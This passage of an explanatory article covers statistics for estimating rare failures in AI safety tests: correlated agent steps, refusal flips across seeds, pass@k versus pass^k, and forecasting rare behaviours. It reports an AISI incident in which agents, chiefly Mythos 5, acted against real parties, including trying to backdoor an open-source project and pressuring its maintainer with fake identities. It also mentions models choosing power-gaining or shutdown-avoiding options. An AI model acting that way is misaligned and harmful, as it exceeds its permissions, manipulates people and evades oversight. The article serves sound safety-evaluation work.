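| Expected number of bad steps in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Runs with at least one bad step | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that the test contains no bad step | practically zero | 37% |

The test contains 10,000 steps in both cases, but for the second agent it provides only 100 independent pieces of evidence. Most agents fall somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two steps of the same run, $n$ runs of $m$ steps give an average about as precise as

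$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. This is the effective sample size. It is 10,000 when $\rho$ is 0 and 100 when $\rho$ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 900.

An agent might enter a risky state in 10% of runs and, in those runs, take a bad action at 10% of steps. The correlation between steps in the same run is then 0.091, and the effective sample size is 1,000. Treating the test as 1,000 independent steps gives a 0.004% chance of seeing no bad action, close to the exact figure of 0.003%. The two figures are not always this close, because the effective sample size formula describes the precision of an average, and the chance of seeing no bad action also depends on how the bad actions are distributed.

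An early choice can affect the rest of a language-model agent's run, as it did in the coding study. A tester who does not know how strongly the steps within a run are correlated should therefore count runs instead of steps when applying the rule of three.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

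The 19 actions were clearly clustered, since most belonged to one line of activity by a single agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

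Only 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, so dividing 19 by 122 to get 16% would overstate the rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 8% rate would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The overall rate also combines results from very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% |
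| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5's true rate is 21%, a tester who ran it only five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing.

These intervals are probably too narrow because some runs affected others. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The Hacker News points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two named models under matching conditions, so the table does not show how they would compare in a fair test. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

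Testers can study a rare event more efficiently by starting from a situation close to it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

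The rate at which an agent attacks in such a copy is a conditional probability. To get the rate in ordinary use, we would have to multiply it by the chance that an agent reaches that situation. If one run in 10,000 gets there and half of those attack, the overall rate is one in 20,000. A hundred runs from the copied situation can estimate how often agents attack once there fairly well, but they provide no information about how often agents get there.

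### Refusals that change with the seed

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's refusal of a harmful request depends on the random draws. Each of four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of five seeds (42 to 46) and four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

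| Model | Temperature 0, 5 replies | Temperature 1, 5 replies | All temperatures, 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Some of these flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average for 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

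The labels are also noisy. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times at temperature 0, but the judge labelled the copies inconsistently for nine of these requests. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature, so its sampling probably contributed to the inconsistency.

Flip rates also depend on the number of replies. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, both behaviours will appear in 23% of five-reply samples and 64% of 20-reply samples. More seeds would therefore probably have revealed more flips. Larsen used the same five seeds for every request, so the results may be correlated and the published error bars may be too narrow.

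Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, because the majority label from three replies agreed with the majority from all 20 about 95% of the time for Llama. This standard is sensible for typical behaviour but too weak for rare failures. A request that produces one harmful reply in 20 has "refusal" as its majority label, so a test that yields only refusals counts as correct. Three replies would include a harmful one only 14% of the time.

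Broadwater's study used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, spread evenly over 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt, the four models had average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99. With 100 replies per prompt, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories.

Broadwater suggests that testers can save money by stopping when a prompt's estimated failure rate settles, typically after 20 to 50 replies. This could mislead testers about rare failures, because an estimate that has been zero from the start also looks settled. Fifty clean replies rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

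Nguyen and colleagues found a larger change when they repeated 50 harmful requests without rewording them, using Llama 2-7B, an older model, at temperature 0.8. With one reply per request, neither of two scoring methods counted a success. With 100 replies per request, a check for common refusal phrases counted a success on all 50, and a judge model counted one on half of them.

The phrase check accepts any reply that contains none of its listed phrases, including nonsense, so its 100% is a poor measure of harm. The judge's 50% may also include mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and checks 100 harmless replies to each request, it will flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests.

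Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings, but their results changed, which suggests that the program did not restart from that seed for every reply.

### Success at least once and success every time

Agent developers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves a task $c$ times in $m$ runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates the two measures for that task as

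$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and averages each over all tasks. The fractions count the ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. If an agent solves a task in nine runs out of ten, any choice of five contains a success, so pass@5 is 1. Half of the 252 possible choices leave out the failed run, so pass^5 is 0.5.

Pass@*k* is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has to pass tests. Pass^*k* is more relevant when every attempt has consequences. An agent that handles a task safely 99% of the time has a pass^100 of 37%. If the tester counts a harmful reply as a pass, pass@*k* measures the risk from a user who keeps asking until the agent gives one.

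The gap between pass@5, the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs, and pass^5, the share solved in all five, can be large even for a fairly good agent. Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold solved 63.5% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Neither formula can reveal a failure that the tester has not seen. If an agent succeeds in all ten runs of a task, its estimated pass^10 is 1, but its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

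### Forecasting failures from a small sample

When a reply does not fail, a tester can learn more by measuring how likely it was to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. When the behaviour is a particular piece of text, the tester can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities. The calculation needs no seed and can give probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

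Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

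On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. The invented numbers below show how quickly the risk can grow when that factor is one half.

| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly reveal no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that fails about a tenth of the time.

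Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. The baseline method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

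| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Fewer underestimates are useful because an underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

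The team also tried to forecast whether a model would choose a harmful option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When no prompt in the test had made the harmful option the more likely one, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecasts. The improvement is small, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent would do.

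The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. The line can also miss a separate group of dangerous queries. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual format that always defeats the model's training, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, and their trend doesn't reflect the risk from the unusual format.

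Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers who adapt their requests to the model's replies break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for the model. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

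Agents are even harder to test, because a harmful action can take many forms and a tester has to estimate their combined probability by sampling instead of calculating it. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 short replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million replies in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. An agent's run can last for hours, and a query that fails once in 10,000 runs would usually show no failures in 100 runs.
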